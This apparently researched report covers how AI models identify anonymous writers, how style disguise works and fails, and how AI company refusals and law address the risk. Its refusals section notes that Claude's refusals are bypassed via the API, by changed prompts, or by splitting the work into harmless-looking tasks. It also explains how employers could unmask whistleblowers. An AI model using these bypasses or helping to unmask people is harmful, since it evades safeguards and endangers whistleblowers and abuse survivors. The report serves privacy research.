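The risk to an anonymous writer depends mainly on who holds samples of their writing. If the samples are on the public web, AI companies have probably trained on them, and anyone with access to a strong model may be able to identify the writer. If they are in an office email archive, the employer can compare them with an unsigned letter, but a stranger can't. Someone whose only long texts are messages to a former partner is at high risk of being identified by that partner but at little risk from strangers.

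### An office of 200 people

Suppose someone in an office of 200 people writes a 600-word letter to a newspaper, saying the company fakes its safety inspections. The newspaper prints the letter in full, and management wants to know who wrote it.

Pasting the letter into a chatbot probably wouldn't identify the writer. Suppose eight of the 200 staff have published a lot online. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it had learned a lot about. If everyone in the office is equally likely to have written the letter, the chance that it names the right person is about 8/200 × 76%, or 3%, plus a little for staff who have posted occasionally. Adding a staff list wouldn't help much, because the model has learned nothing about most of the people on it. If it guessed, it would probably pick one of the eight, such as the colleague with a popular blog.

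But the company also has years of everyone's email. One 500-word sample from each employee is about 133,000 tokens in total, less than a seventh of a million-token context window. In the Enron test, a tournament ranked an email by the right person in its top five 74% of the time, and models have improved since. More email would help, just as more articles helped when Zhang and Zhang tested their system on journalists.

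A letter to a newspaper is harder to match to its writer's emails than another email is. Wang (2025), in *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models*, cites research in which one person's texts in two genres differed more than two people's texts in the same genre.

Wang also works through an example based on a real lawsuit. The game company Machine Zone sued the anonymous writer of a critical review on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, for disclosing confidential information. Glassdoor refused the company's demand to identify the writer, and an appeals court sided with the site. Wang then asked what might have happened if Machine Zone had analysed the review itself, using 17 other people as stand-ins for the suspects. With about 6,500 words by each, a program that counted function words ranked the right person first, but with a probability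 of only 18%, compared with 6% for a random guess.

An 18% probability is a poor reason to accuse anyone, but employers usually have other evidence. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) points out that workplaces have become more heavily documented. The company may know who opened the inspection files and who attended the meeting that the letter describes. To see how such records combine with evidence from style, suppose the letter's style matches its writer's emails, and one colleague in 25 (an invented figure) would match equally well by chance.

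| Possible writers | Chance that a given person wrote it | Chance if their emails match |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 staff | 0.5% | 11% |
| 40 in one department | 2.5% | 39% |
| 12 who opened the files | 8% | 69% |
| 3 who attended the meeting | 33% | 93% |

Among all 200 staff, about eight other people would match as well as the writer. Among the 12 who opened the files, usually nobody else would. The company's records rule out most of the staff, and the style comparison can usually pick out the writer from those who remain. This assumes that the writer is on the list and isn't, for example, a former employee.

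Some managers would use a chatbot to try to identify a whistleblower. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff look for the author of an anonymous letter about someone he had hired. They failed, even after asking an American law-enforcement agency for help, and in 2018 British regulators fined Staley about £642,000. Asking a chatbot costs less, and fewer people would know about it.

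There seems to be no public record from 2025 or 2026 of a language model exposing a whistleblower. But such cases could go unrecorded, because an employee whose manager acted on a chatbot's guess might never find out why their contract wasn't renewed. *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm* (Loftus, 2026) describes a leaked memo in which an official at ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, told employees that a new AI service would protect them. Some people feared that the agency could instead use the service to find whistleblowers.

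The lawyer Rebecca Foxwell notes in *Understanding Risks Of Employees' AI-Drafted Complaints* that employees increasingly draft complaints with AI. This may hide some of their writing style, but the complaint still has to describe events that only a few people saw.

### Earlier unmaskings

People have exposed famous anonymous writers by their style before, but each time they needed other evidence.

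The FBI hunted the Unabomber for 17 years before *The Washington Post* printed his 35,000-word manifesto in 1995. Theodore Kaczynski's brother, whose wife had first suspected him, recognised the ideas and some of the phrases. Kaczynski lived alone in a cabin in Montana, and few people besides his family had samples of his writing. The letters he had sent them led to a search of the cabin, where the FBI found the proof.

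*Primary Colors*, a novel based on Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, came out anonymously in January 1996. Within weeks Donald Foster, an English professor, compared it with the work of several journalists and named Joe Klein of *Newsweek*. Klein denied it for months, then admitted it in July after *The Washington Post* had an expert compare his handwriting with notes on an early manuscript. Foster was right about Klein, but he had also attributed an anonymous funeral elegy to Shakespeare, a claim he withdrew in 2002.

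In 2013 *The Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith. The newspaper noticed that Rowling and Galbraith shared an agent and a publisher. It also asked two academics to compare the novel with books by Rowling and a few other novelists. Rowling's were the closest overall, but the comparison could not rule out the thousands of novelists it didn't include. Rowling admitted writing the novel when the newspaper asked her. The tip had come from a friend of her lawyer's wife.

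A language model can now suggest a name, as the brother, the professor and the tipster did. It might need only a chapter to suggest Rowling or Klein, because they had published so much. The other evidence is as hard to get as before, unless the person looking is an employer with access logs.

### What whistleblower law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Article 9 requires organisations to run reporting channels that keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. Article 16 forbids staff who handle a report from revealing that identity to anyone else without the whistleblower's explicit consent, except in some official investigations and court cases. The ban also covers any information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce who the whistleblower is.

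The drafters were probably thinking of details such as job titles and dates. But if a model can name the author of a text, the text itself is information of this kind. A compliance officer who forwards a complaint word for word to the accused manager may then be breaking the rule. No court seems to have ruled on this. A summary in the officer's own words would be safer.

The duty in Article 16 binds only people who handle reports. In Ireland's version, published by the Law Reform Commission, it applies to a person "to whom a report is made or transmitted". A manager who copies the letter from the newspaper and asks a model who wrote it has received no report and disclosed nothing, so Article 16 doesn't forbid this, though data-protection law might. American securities law has a similar gap. The Securities and Exchange Commission must not release information that could reasonably be expected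 to reveal a whistleblower, but that rule doesn't restrict the employer.

The European Union directive forbids employers from punishing whistleblowers, including those who reported anonymously and were later identified. If a worker shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves that it had good reasons. To benefit from this presumption, the worker has to admit to writing the report. A colleague whom the company punishes by mistake might still have a claim, but could not rely on the presumption, because they reported nothing.

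The letter in the example also went to a newspaper. The directive protects people who go public only in certain circumstances, such as when the official channels have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. The writer would have to argue that faked safety inspections qualify.

### Peer reviewers

Many peer reviewers have published dozens of papers under their own names, and any rejected author can use a model that learned from those papers to try to identify them. Desai and colleagues found that seniority made a large difference among the six people who volunteered their own reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior people in 66% of their 174 ordinary reviews, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 71%. The other four people wrote 92 reviews, and the models identified them in 23% and 14% of those. Models are therefore worst at exposing junior researchers, who have the most to lose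 by offending a professor. But even 14% is a lot for a reviewer who was promised anonymity, and that figure will probably rise.

Authors are losing their anonymity too. Gloire and Mitra argue that conferences need to rethink how they keep reviewing fair when a reviewer can ask a model who wrote a submission.

Some peer reviewers have already lost their anonymity. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to manage reviewing, revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviews of each paper). ICLR reported that people had collected the details of more than 10,000 of its submissions, and that one person had posted reviewers' names in public comments on 600 papers. Outsiders harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR later said that reviewers felt pressure to change their scores.

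ICLR restored all reviews and scores to what they had been before the discussion period, and gave every paper a new area chair. Other organisers responded as well:

- NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* called any use of the leaked names a serious violation.
- ACL, which runs the main conferences on language technology, threatened bans of several years.
- ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* announced replacements for the compromised chairs of nine papers, to reduce the risk of retaliation.
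- ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025) promised that the conference would not tolerate harassment or misuse of information.

Most of these measures concern leaked names, not names that a model infers from a review. The bans on doxxing and retaliation should apply however someone learned the name, but they are hard to enforce. Retaliation can take the form of a harsh review two years later or a lukewarm job reference, and the reason for either is rarely given.

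As of December 5, 2026, no major conference seems to have responded to the results of Desai and colleagues, which were then four days old. Some existing rules make it harder for reviewers to stay anonymous. ICML 2026 had two policies on language models, one of which banned them entirely while the other let reviewers use them to polish their reviews. A reviewer under the stricter policy was not allowed to have a chatbot reword a review to disguise its style. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers had broken rules they had agreed to.

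The OpenReview leak named the right people, but Fable 5.2, given ICML's public list of reviewers, still named the wrong person for about one review in four. The wrong person would often be a better-known researcher on the same subject, who may well review the angry author's next paper or grant proposal, or apply for a job in the author's department. That person can deny writing the review but can't prove the denial, because only the organisers know who wrote it. The organisers can't help much, because if they confirmed every true denial, authors could find the real reviewer by elimination.

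### Forums, abusive partners and chatbots

Someone who leaves an abusive partner and asks for advice on a forum under a new username has probably published little under their own name, so a model is unlikely to name them. But the former partner may have thousands of the writer's messages, and knows their children's ages, the town they moved to and what happened on a particular night. A former partner who finds the post may be able to identify the writer without software. Software could now help them find it, because systems like the one built by Lermen and colleagues search large numbers of accounts for matching facts. A false match would also be dangerous, because it would direct the former partner's attention to a stranger.

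For other pseudonymous users, the risk depends mainly on whether they have also written a lot under a traceable name. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes an in-between case, in which a professional wants to anonymously add context about a person accused of misconduct at a conference. The model would only have to choose among the fifty or a hundred people who were there. This is much like the 200-person office, except that many attendees have published enough for a model to recognize their writing already.

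People also confide in chatbots without giving their names. Piper wrote in The Argument that Claude now knows who she is "within a few exchanges of any substance". Her tests don't quite show this, because she asked the model to name the writer in each of them. Researchers have shown that chat models track traits such as a user's age and education, but it is an open question whether they also guess who the user is without being asked. If they do, it would make little difference to most people's privacy from the AI company, which already has their email address and often their payment details. It could matter more on a counselling app or helpline that uses a company's model and deliberately collects no names. If the model worked out who a caller was, it could include the name in a summary of the conversation, giving the helpline's staff information they hadn't asked for.

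### Is anonymity ending?

Piper claimed in April 2026 that AI tools could probably unmask any writer with a large body of work under their own name, unless that writer had been extremely careful for years. Fable 5.2's results for popular novelists, reviewers for the *Nature* family of journals and the most active Reddit users, all 69% or higher, come close to supporting her claim, though "any" was too strong.

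Mills replied that people who aren't famous have nothing to worry about for now. Test results support this for people with almost no online presence. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 281 comments by Reddit users it reported no knowledge of, and it named the right user in all five runs for only 0.4% of the comments. For comments by the 39 users it had the most knowledge of, the figure was 93%.

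People who are neither famous nor completely unknown are a problem for Mills's view. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote a third of the comments by people who had posted in a forum roughly one to four times a week. Those people weren't famous, and neither were most of the ICML reviewers. Mills did say that the ability to identify arbitrary people might arrive in a month or in a decade.

The risk is also spreading to more people. Fable 5.2 was nearly twice as accurate as Opus 5.5 even for Reddit users with only 1 to 50 posts. Piper expects that within a year or two companies will be able to paste an anonymous Glassdoor review into a model and learn who wrote it. Models working from memory are still far from identifying most employees this way, but an employer can already compare the review with its own email archive.

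Another Techdirt reader raised a better objection to Piper, that the models in these examples relied heavily on subject matter. People often write anonymously to discuss something they would never discuss under their own name, and in that case the subject helps the model much less. Ben Werdmüller's experience fits this. In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, he reports that Claude named him from an essay on the open social web, his usual topic, but not from a short story. Piper's school report and Stevens's paragraphs on jiu-jitsu are counterexamples, but there are only a few. Researchers would need to test many texts on subjects that their authors had kept out of their public writing, and nobody seems to have done so.

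Some people see a benefit in unmasking anonymous writers. *Another vivid example*, by the blogger aritang, reports that some researchers called the OpenReview leak karma. They pointed to a reviewer who had listed 40 weaknesses and 40 questions in every review, then quickly raised a score after the names leaked. Victims of online harassment have a stronger claim to know who is behind an account.

Attribution is likely to help abusers more than their victims, though. An abuser looking for a victim usually knows them, and so has a short list of candidates and plenty of writing samples. Someone harassed by an anonymous stranger has neither. Threats also tend to be much shorter than the 200-word comments in the Reddit test. A comparison could help a victim who suspects someone they know, but a court can order the platform to hand over the account's records, which avoids the need to guess.

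## Does disguising one's style work?

Anonymous writers can disguise their style only in texts they haven't yet published, and how much they need to change depends on who is trying to identify them. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) cites an earlier calculation that 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution of a Federalist paper from Madison to Hamilton. The calculation altered only the word counts, so the changed essay didn't have to make sense. It also assumed an opponent who only counts words, and one who recognizes a writer's opinions is harder to fool.

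### Writing differently on purpose

Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to test whether ordinary people could hide their style by hand. Each person submitted at least 6,500 words of old essays or reports, then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighborhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. In the second, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. The task took about an hour.

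The researchers trained three attribution programs on the old writing. The strongest measured 557 features, including 403 function words. The programs could be over 95% accurate on ordinary essays, but on the disguised passages they did about as well as guessing, and only the strongest stayed above chance. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. Many participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and their disguised passages did have shorter sentences and simpler words.

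The experiment made disguise look more effective than it was. The researchers measured accuracy on undisguised writing using the old essays, and one person's essays often share a subject, which helps a program recognize the writer. The disguised passages were about neighborhoods, unlike most of the old essays, so accuracy would have fallen even if nobody had tried to disguise their style.

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the experiment with a control group. They randomly assigned new participants to describe their neighborhood normally, with a disguise, or in McCarthy's style. They also ran the control group's essays through Google's translation service, into another language and back into English. This is how often the 557-feature program (slightly reduced in their version) named the right author:

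| | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| No disguise | 49% | 37% | 32% |
| Hiding one's style | 29% | 14% | 7% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 35% | 22% | 19% |
| Translation into Japanese and back | 35% | 24% | 21% |
| Translation into German and back | 39% | 27% | 24% |

The disguise worked, and with 15 candidates it reduced the program's accuracy to about chance. But accuracy was only 32% without the disguise, much lower than the program reaches on old essays. The groups were also small, with 17 to 27 people each, and the two manual methods ranked in the opposite order from 2012, when imitation lowered the best program's accuracy more than plain hiding did. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may find McCarthy easier to imitate when describing their day than when describing their neighborhood.

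A writer who copies a colleague's habits well enough to fool a program also harms the colleague, who is wrongly identified as the author. Language models can do some of this too. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, wrote Reddit comments imitating particular users and then traced the comments to those users. But a prompted imitation may still fail when someone compares it with the real person's writing, as *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found.

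### Letting software do it

Most people can't keep up a false style for long, so researchers have tried to automate the disguise. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) sorts the methods into those that modify the existing text and those that generate new text.

Machine translation was an early favorite for disguising style, but in 2012 it neither hid authors nor translated well. Brennan and colleagues took a line from Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever", and sent it through German and Japanese. It came back beginning "You are dead, that there always is set". By 2019, when Wang and colleagues collected their essays, translation had improved a lot and hid the author about as well as imitating McCarthy did. But misspellings could survive it. One participant's "optomistic" came back from German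 unchanged, and a misspelling that only one candidate makes is very strong evidence of authorship.

Word substitution changes less of the text. A program called Mutant-X replaces words with synonyms, tests each version on its own attribution program, and keeps the versions that program is least able to attribute to the real author. The results can be ungrammatical. In an example from *JAMDEC* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024), Mutant-X changed a warning that an ex with a grudge "can do a lot of damage in a short amount of time" to "able ought a lot of damage in a length quantity of time".

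Their own system, JAMDEC, writes new sentences but forces them to keep the important words. It uses GPT2-XL, an old model small enough to run on the writer's own computer, so the text never goes to an AI company. For each sentence it works in three steps:

1. It picks out keywords. One way is to take the words that a language model finds hardest to predict, since these probably carry the content.
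2. It generates many candidate sentences that contain the keywords and differ from one another.
3. It throws out candidates that don't match the original's meaning or aren't grammatical. If the user has samples of the author's writing, it can then choose the candidate least like them.

In the second step, JAMDEC looks for sentences with a high value of

score = P(y | x) + λ₁ × D(y, Y) + λ₂ × C(y)

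Here y is the candidate sentence and x is the text before it. P is the probability that the model assigns to y, which favors fluent sentences. D measures how much y differs from Y, the candidates already chosen. C measures how well y includes the keywords. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much variety and content count. If no candidate survives the third step, the basic version keeps the original sentence, including the author's style.

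On 49 passages by ten people, rewriting with JAMDEC had a drop rate of 0.44 against one attribution program, compared with 0.19 for translation. The drop rate measures how much the program's accuracy falls. Against another program, JAMDEC's drop rate was −0.03, so that program was no less accurate on the rewritten passages. A writer can't know which program an employer will use, and testing a disguise against one program is little evidence that it will work against another.

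JAMDEC's sentences are more fluent than Mutant-X's, but they can still change the meaning of the original. In the warning above, the ex did the damage, but in JAMDEC's version he has a grudge against "the person who caused him lot of damage to his life".

### Hiding, meaning and fluency

Fisher and colleagues judge a disguise by whether it hides the author, keeps the meaning, and reads well. These goals conflict. For example, a page of random words hides the author completely but loses the meaning and is unreadable.

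Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, measured the trade-off on blog posts by ten people. Their method uses a small language model to describe an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five texts, then rewrite new texts to avoid those habits. They compared this with a method that replaces telltale phrases and with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to the choice of words. In the table, attribution is an F1 score out of 100. Similarity compares embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, and is 1 if they are identical. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so high numbers usually mean it is hard to read.

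| Method | Attribution (F1) | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 66 | 1.00 | 41 |
| Heavy noise | 7 | 0.59 | 8,770 |
| Light noise | 61 | 0.83 | 905 |
| Replacing telltale phrases | 30 | 0.70 | 368 |
| Style-guided rewriting, Llama 3.2 | 26 | 0.70 | 42 |
| Style-guided rewriting, MiniCPM3 | 49 | 0.82 | 62 |

Heavy noise hides the author because it destroys the post. Rewriting with a language model keeps the text as smooth as the original, but hiding the author better can still mean changing the post more. Llama hid the author much better than MiniCPM, but its rewrites were further from the original. In one example, it turned "an interesting article on human stupidity" into an intriguing piece about "human behavior patterns", which is politer but changes the meaning.

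Knowing the author's habits in advance mattered little. When Khan and colleagues told Llama only to write neutrally, without describing the author, the F1 score for the blogs was 24. This disguised them slightly better than including the description did, but lost more of the content. Wang similarly found in a 2025 dissertation that a plain instruction to write differently, given to models with 8 or 9 billion weights, reduced the performance of attribution programs to nearly chance. Adding personas or sample texts to imitate often made the disguise worse. The small models also beat much larger commercial ones, and people can run them offline. Wang and colleagues consider an online translation service an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower whose opponent monitors internet traffic.

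Heavy rewriting leaves marks of its own. Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, had models alternately imitate and disguise the same texts for five rounds. A commercial detector rated the disguised versions as likely to be machine-written. Their subjects also drifted, and speeches by American presidents that were originally about war, jobs and elections became generic and repetitive. No human readers judged the results, so it isn't known how well the disguises would have fooled people.

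### What a strong model still recognizes

The attribution programs in these experiments chose among at most 45 people and had only a few samples from each. Claude and Gemini have learned about many thousands of people in training, and they also use a text's content to identify who wrote it.

Desai and colleagues therefore had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite their texts, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content. Argon rewrote each text twice. Then Opus 5.5 and Argon each tried to name the author, with no samples and no list. The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over the two rewrites:

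| Texts | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 41% → 16% | 41% → 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% → 10% | 10% → 7% |
| Journal reviews | 21% → 15% | 24% → 15% |
| Stories | 20% → 16% | 19% → 16% |
| Papers | 35% → 31% | 32% → 25% |

Rewriting made authors harder to identify in every kind of text. For the private reviews, it removed well over half of the correct answers, but an identification rate of 15% is still high for a method meant to bring it to zero. Rewriting helped least with papers and stories because new wording doesn't change a paper's subject or a story's plot.

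Rewriting also gave the least protection to the writers the model knew best, who needed it most. Opus 5.5 gave its highest familiarity ratings to the writers of 34 stories. It named 32 of them from the original stories and an average of 27.5 from the rewritten versions. These published writers weren't hiding, but a famous novelist publishing under a new name would have the same problem.

The figures probably understate the danger, because the researchers didn't give the rewritten texts to Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model they tested.

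Texts that a detector labeled AI-written were much harder to trace to their authors. The models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the 770 journal reviews that Pangram put in this group. A review written by a chatbot hides its author much better than one reworded by a chatbot, probably because rewording keeps the reviewer's judgment. If the chatbot read the manuscript and decided what to criticize, the text contains much less of the reviewer. Other evidence from Desai and colleagues fits this account. When Fable 5.2 named an ICML reviewer correctly, its explanation was more likely to mention technical reasoning or references to earlier work. When it was wrong, it more often relied on the format of the review.

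Reviewers who use chatbots may also be less well known, so a fair comparison would need each reviewer to write one review alone and have a chatbot write another.

Even if this kind of rewriting does protect the writer, it removes nearly everything that made the text worth writing. An editor would get the chatbot's opinion of a manuscript instead of the reviewer's. A whistleblower can't use it at all, because a letter is useless if the model omits or blurs the events it was meant to report. A rewriting tool is best used only to change the wording. The writer first removes identifying facts by hand, then has an offline model reword the text, then checks every sentence against the original. The check matters because these tools make mistakes that nobody would notice without the original. In one test by Fisher and colleagues, translation turned an ex with a grudge into "an old man who holds a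 knife".

### Disguising a program

Rewritten code is easier to check than rewritten prose, because a program that still passes its tests probably still does the same thing. Programmers also have tools that format code automatically, and they can rename every variable in a few keystrokes.

Scrambling names and removing comments does little to hide a programmer from software that reads syntax trees, the diagrams of a program's structure. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested a commercial tool that makes both changes, and their random forest identified 20 programmers about 99% of the time, both before and after. A much more drastic tool turns functions into instructions for an invented processor and adds a simulator to run them. It reduced accuracy from 96% to 67%, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The resulting code is unreadable, so no open-source project would accept it.

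To hide better while staying readable, a programmer has to change the structure itself. These two pieces of C++ print the same list of whole numbers:

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    cout << a[i] << endl;
```

```cpp
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    printf("%d\n", a[i]);
    i++;
}
```

The second uses a different kind of loop, keeps its counter in a different place, and prints with a different part of the language's library. An attribution program that associates someone with "for" loops and "cout" can no longer use either clue.

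Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, automated changes of this type. Their system applies rewriting rules that don't change a program's behavior, checks the attribution program's confidence after each round, and continues from the most promising versions. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a way of exploring long sequences of choices that game-playing programs also use. On code by 204 contest programmers, the system reduced the accuracy of two attribution methods from more than 88% to about 1%. It could also make one programmer's code look like another's.

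Disguising style has also worked on code from real projects. In *Adversarial Authorship Attribution in Open-Source Projects* (2019), Matyukhina, Stakhanova and colleagues collected code from GitHub and used it to imitate the developers' styles. Their disguises kept the code readable and, in some tests, reduced the rate of correct identification to 0%.

These are the best results for any disguise, in code or prose, but Quiring and colleagues' system could check the attribution program's output after every change. A contributor hiding from a government can't do that. They could test changes on a public attribution program and hope that the government's works similarly, but JAMDEC's uneven results on two programs suggest that it often won't.

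To counter disguise, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*, trained attribution networks on many automatically restyled copies of each programmer's files, so that the networks had to learn habits that restyling doesn't change. This cut the success rate of attacks meant to hide an author by 41% on average, and of attacks meant to imitate a particular person by 23%, though many attacks still succeeded. Choi and colleagues found that general-purpose language models were somewhat resistant to such attacks without special training, perhaps because they don't depend on a fixed list of features that an attacker can manipulate.

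### When an AI assistant writes the code

By 2026, many programmers had stopped writing much of their code by hand, which changes their style even when they aren't trying to disguise it. There is little direct evidence of how much of a programmer's own style remains, and the best clues come from experiments on other questions.

Models have a structural style of their own, which a simple trained program could still detect after Barkhordar and Thapa had cleaned up the code. If an assistant writes a whole function from a one-line request, the syntax tree presumably reflects the assistant's style. The degree of help probably matters, since Fable 5.2 named fewer reviewers when Pangram labeled their reviews mixed, and far fewer when it labeled them AI-written. By analogy, a programmer who accepts an occasional suggested line would stay fairly recognizable, while one who hands over entire tasks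 would leave little of their own style in the code.

But coding assistants read the surrounding files and usually follow the conventions they find, so an assistant working in someone's old project may reproduce that person's naming and layout. Many programmers also keep a file of standing instructions for the assistant, with their preferences about tests, error messages and libraries. If that file is in the public repository, it links those preferences to a username. The programmer also still decides what to build and how to split it into parts, and those decisions can identify them in much the same way that a reviewer's choice of objections does.

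Researchers could test this by taking files that a few hundred programmers wrote before AI assistants existed, having a current model rewrite them to different degrees, and measuring how quickly attribution accuracy falls as the rewriting increases. They would also have to test new code that the same people wrote with an assistant, because a rewritten function keeps its original plan, while an assistant starting from a request may choose a different one.

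An AI assistant is a poor disguise for someone in real danger, even if it hides their style. Popular assistants run on a company's servers, under an account with an email address and often a credit card, so using one creates a record that a court can demand. Running a model on one's own machine avoids this.

### How disguises come undone

Rewording a text or restructuring a program's loops doesn't change its content. Vitalik Buterin's translated post still showed how he explains mathematics, and a new style would barely hinder a system like the one Lermen and colleagues built, because it matches facts. In code, the equivalent clues are a bug that only one company's customers would notice and the files a contributor keeps returning to.

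An attacker can also train a program on disguised text. Khan and colleagues tested this on restaurant and shop reviews by nine people. An attribution program trained on the original reviews had an F1 score of 77 on undisguised text and 21 on rewritten text. Retraining it on rewritten reviews raised the second score to 35, less than half its score on undisguised text, so the disguise was still largely effective. But an employer could do the same by running all staff emails through the likely rewriting tools and comparing the letter with the results. Similarly, compiling a program fails to hide its author because the compiler's changes are regular enough to learn.

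The disguise itself may be noticeable. *Is Fake a Writing Style* looked for signs that a writer had altered their style, and warned that readers could take such signs as evidence of harmful intent. It concluded that a good defense should be invisible. Rewriting by a language model was close to invisible in 2023, but no longer is. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could tell who had supplied a text's ideas and who had supplied its prose. When a person had the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose, Fable 5.2 recognized the AI's prose 81% of the time and the human ideas 99% of the time. The AI had changed only a few words in some of these texts.

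Whether chatbot prose makes a writer stand out depends on what everyone else is doing. In an office where half the staff polish their emails with a chatbot, a complaint in chatbot prose doesn't single anyone out. In a project whose maintainers distrust AI-written contributions, it may get a newcomer's work rejected, or make them look like an attacker such as Jia Tan, the pseudonymous contributor who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils.

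A writing style is harder to disguise for years than for one short text. Participants in the experiments had to do it for 500 words, but a pseudonymous contributor may write for years, including late-night bug reports and arguments they care about. If a careful writer has a 1% chance of giving themselves away in any one post, the chance of never slipping over 200 posts is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real posts aren't independent, and some writers are much more careful than others, but the risk still grows with the number of posts. One slip is usually enough to expose the writer, because the username links it to everything else the account has posted.

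Brennan and colleagues mention a blog called "Gay Girl in Damascus", which an American wrote while posing as a Syrian he had invented. Investigators exposed the hoax by other means, but the blog's style also closely matched his own writing.

A disguise also has to work against future models, because old posts stay online, and so do copies of deleted ones.

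## What can AI companies, platforms and the law do?

Rewording protects a writer only partly, and it does nothing for texts that are already public. Desai and colleagues think AI companies could reduce the risk by having their models refuse more often to name authors. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their results before publishing them.

### Refusing to answer

Anthropic's models already sometimes refuse to identify anonymous writers, but how often may depend on whether they are used through Claude Code or the API. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the usernames behind 1,258 Reddit comments. It gave no answer for 323 (26%) through Claude Code and 14 (1%) through the API.

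They also tried both routes on the 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments with which they had compared a short question and their usual prompt. Each row covers 500 texts:

| Texts | Prompt | Refusals, API | Refusals, Claude Code | Correct names, API | Correct names, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal reviews | Short question | 22 | 205 | 128 | 47 |
| Journal reviews | Usual prompt | 14 | 268 | 134 | 97 |
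| Reddit comments | Short question | 77 | 443 | 157 | 22 |
| Reddit comments | Usual prompt | 16 | 199 | 181 | 145 |

The reason for the gap is unclear. Claude Code's standard instructions and tools can't explain it, because the researchers had replaced the instructions with their own and switched off the tools.

People can easily get around these refusals by asking through the API or changing the prompt. The refusals also removed a larger share of the wrong names than of the right ones. For journal reviews and the short question, 73% of the names given through Claude Code were right, compared with 44% through the API. Fewer people are wrongly named as a result, but the remaining names are more useful to anyone hunting for the author.

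In Claude Code, Fable 5.2 refused the short question about Reddit comments 443 times. It mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person in 422 of those refusals and privacy in only 6. If the risk of a wrong name is the reason for the refusals, they may become rarer as the models become more accurate.

### Why refusals are hard to aim

A company could train its models to refuse more firmly, but it would have to decide what to refuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because their system splits the work into summarizing posts, searching for similar summaries and ranking candidates. Recruiters do much the same when they match applicants to jobs. Li (2026) also reports in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that breaking the work into harmless-looking tasks can bypass existing safeguards.

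The question "Who wrote this?" is much easier to spot. But a scholar asks it about an unsigned pamphlet, a forensic linguist about a threatening letter, and Kelsey Piper about her own drafts. The text doesn't show who is asking. A blanket refusal would stop all three, while a determined attacker could switch to another company's model.

Partial limits on naming authors also have problems. A model could decline to suggest a name but confirm or reject one that the user supplies, so that people could test their own exposure. But an attacker could then try every name on a list. At three cents a question, testing all 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers would cost about $110. A model could instead refuse only when the author is a living private person, but it would have to identify the author first, and the refusal would tell the user that it had recognized someone. Neither rule would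 help the office worker whose employer supplies everyone's emails, because the employer also supplies the names.

Companies can also watch for suspicious patterns of use, as Lermen and colleagues suggest. An account that submits thousands of unsigned reviews should be noticeable, but a manager who submits one unsigned letter would not be. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. This matters little for now because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which can be downloaded, is very bad at naming authors.

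### What the companies' rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most direct rule, which forbids using Claude to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It allows journalism, content moderation and authorized security research, unless they are done for one of those purposes. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the current version took effect on November 12, 2026.

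A second rule in the policy could matter to whistleblowers. If Claude recommends disciplining or firing a worker, a qualified person has to review the recommendation, and the worker has to learn that AI was involved. But the rule exempts research that stops short of a recommendation, so a manager who asked Claude only for the letter writer's name, and then decided alone what to do, could argue that the rule didn't apply.

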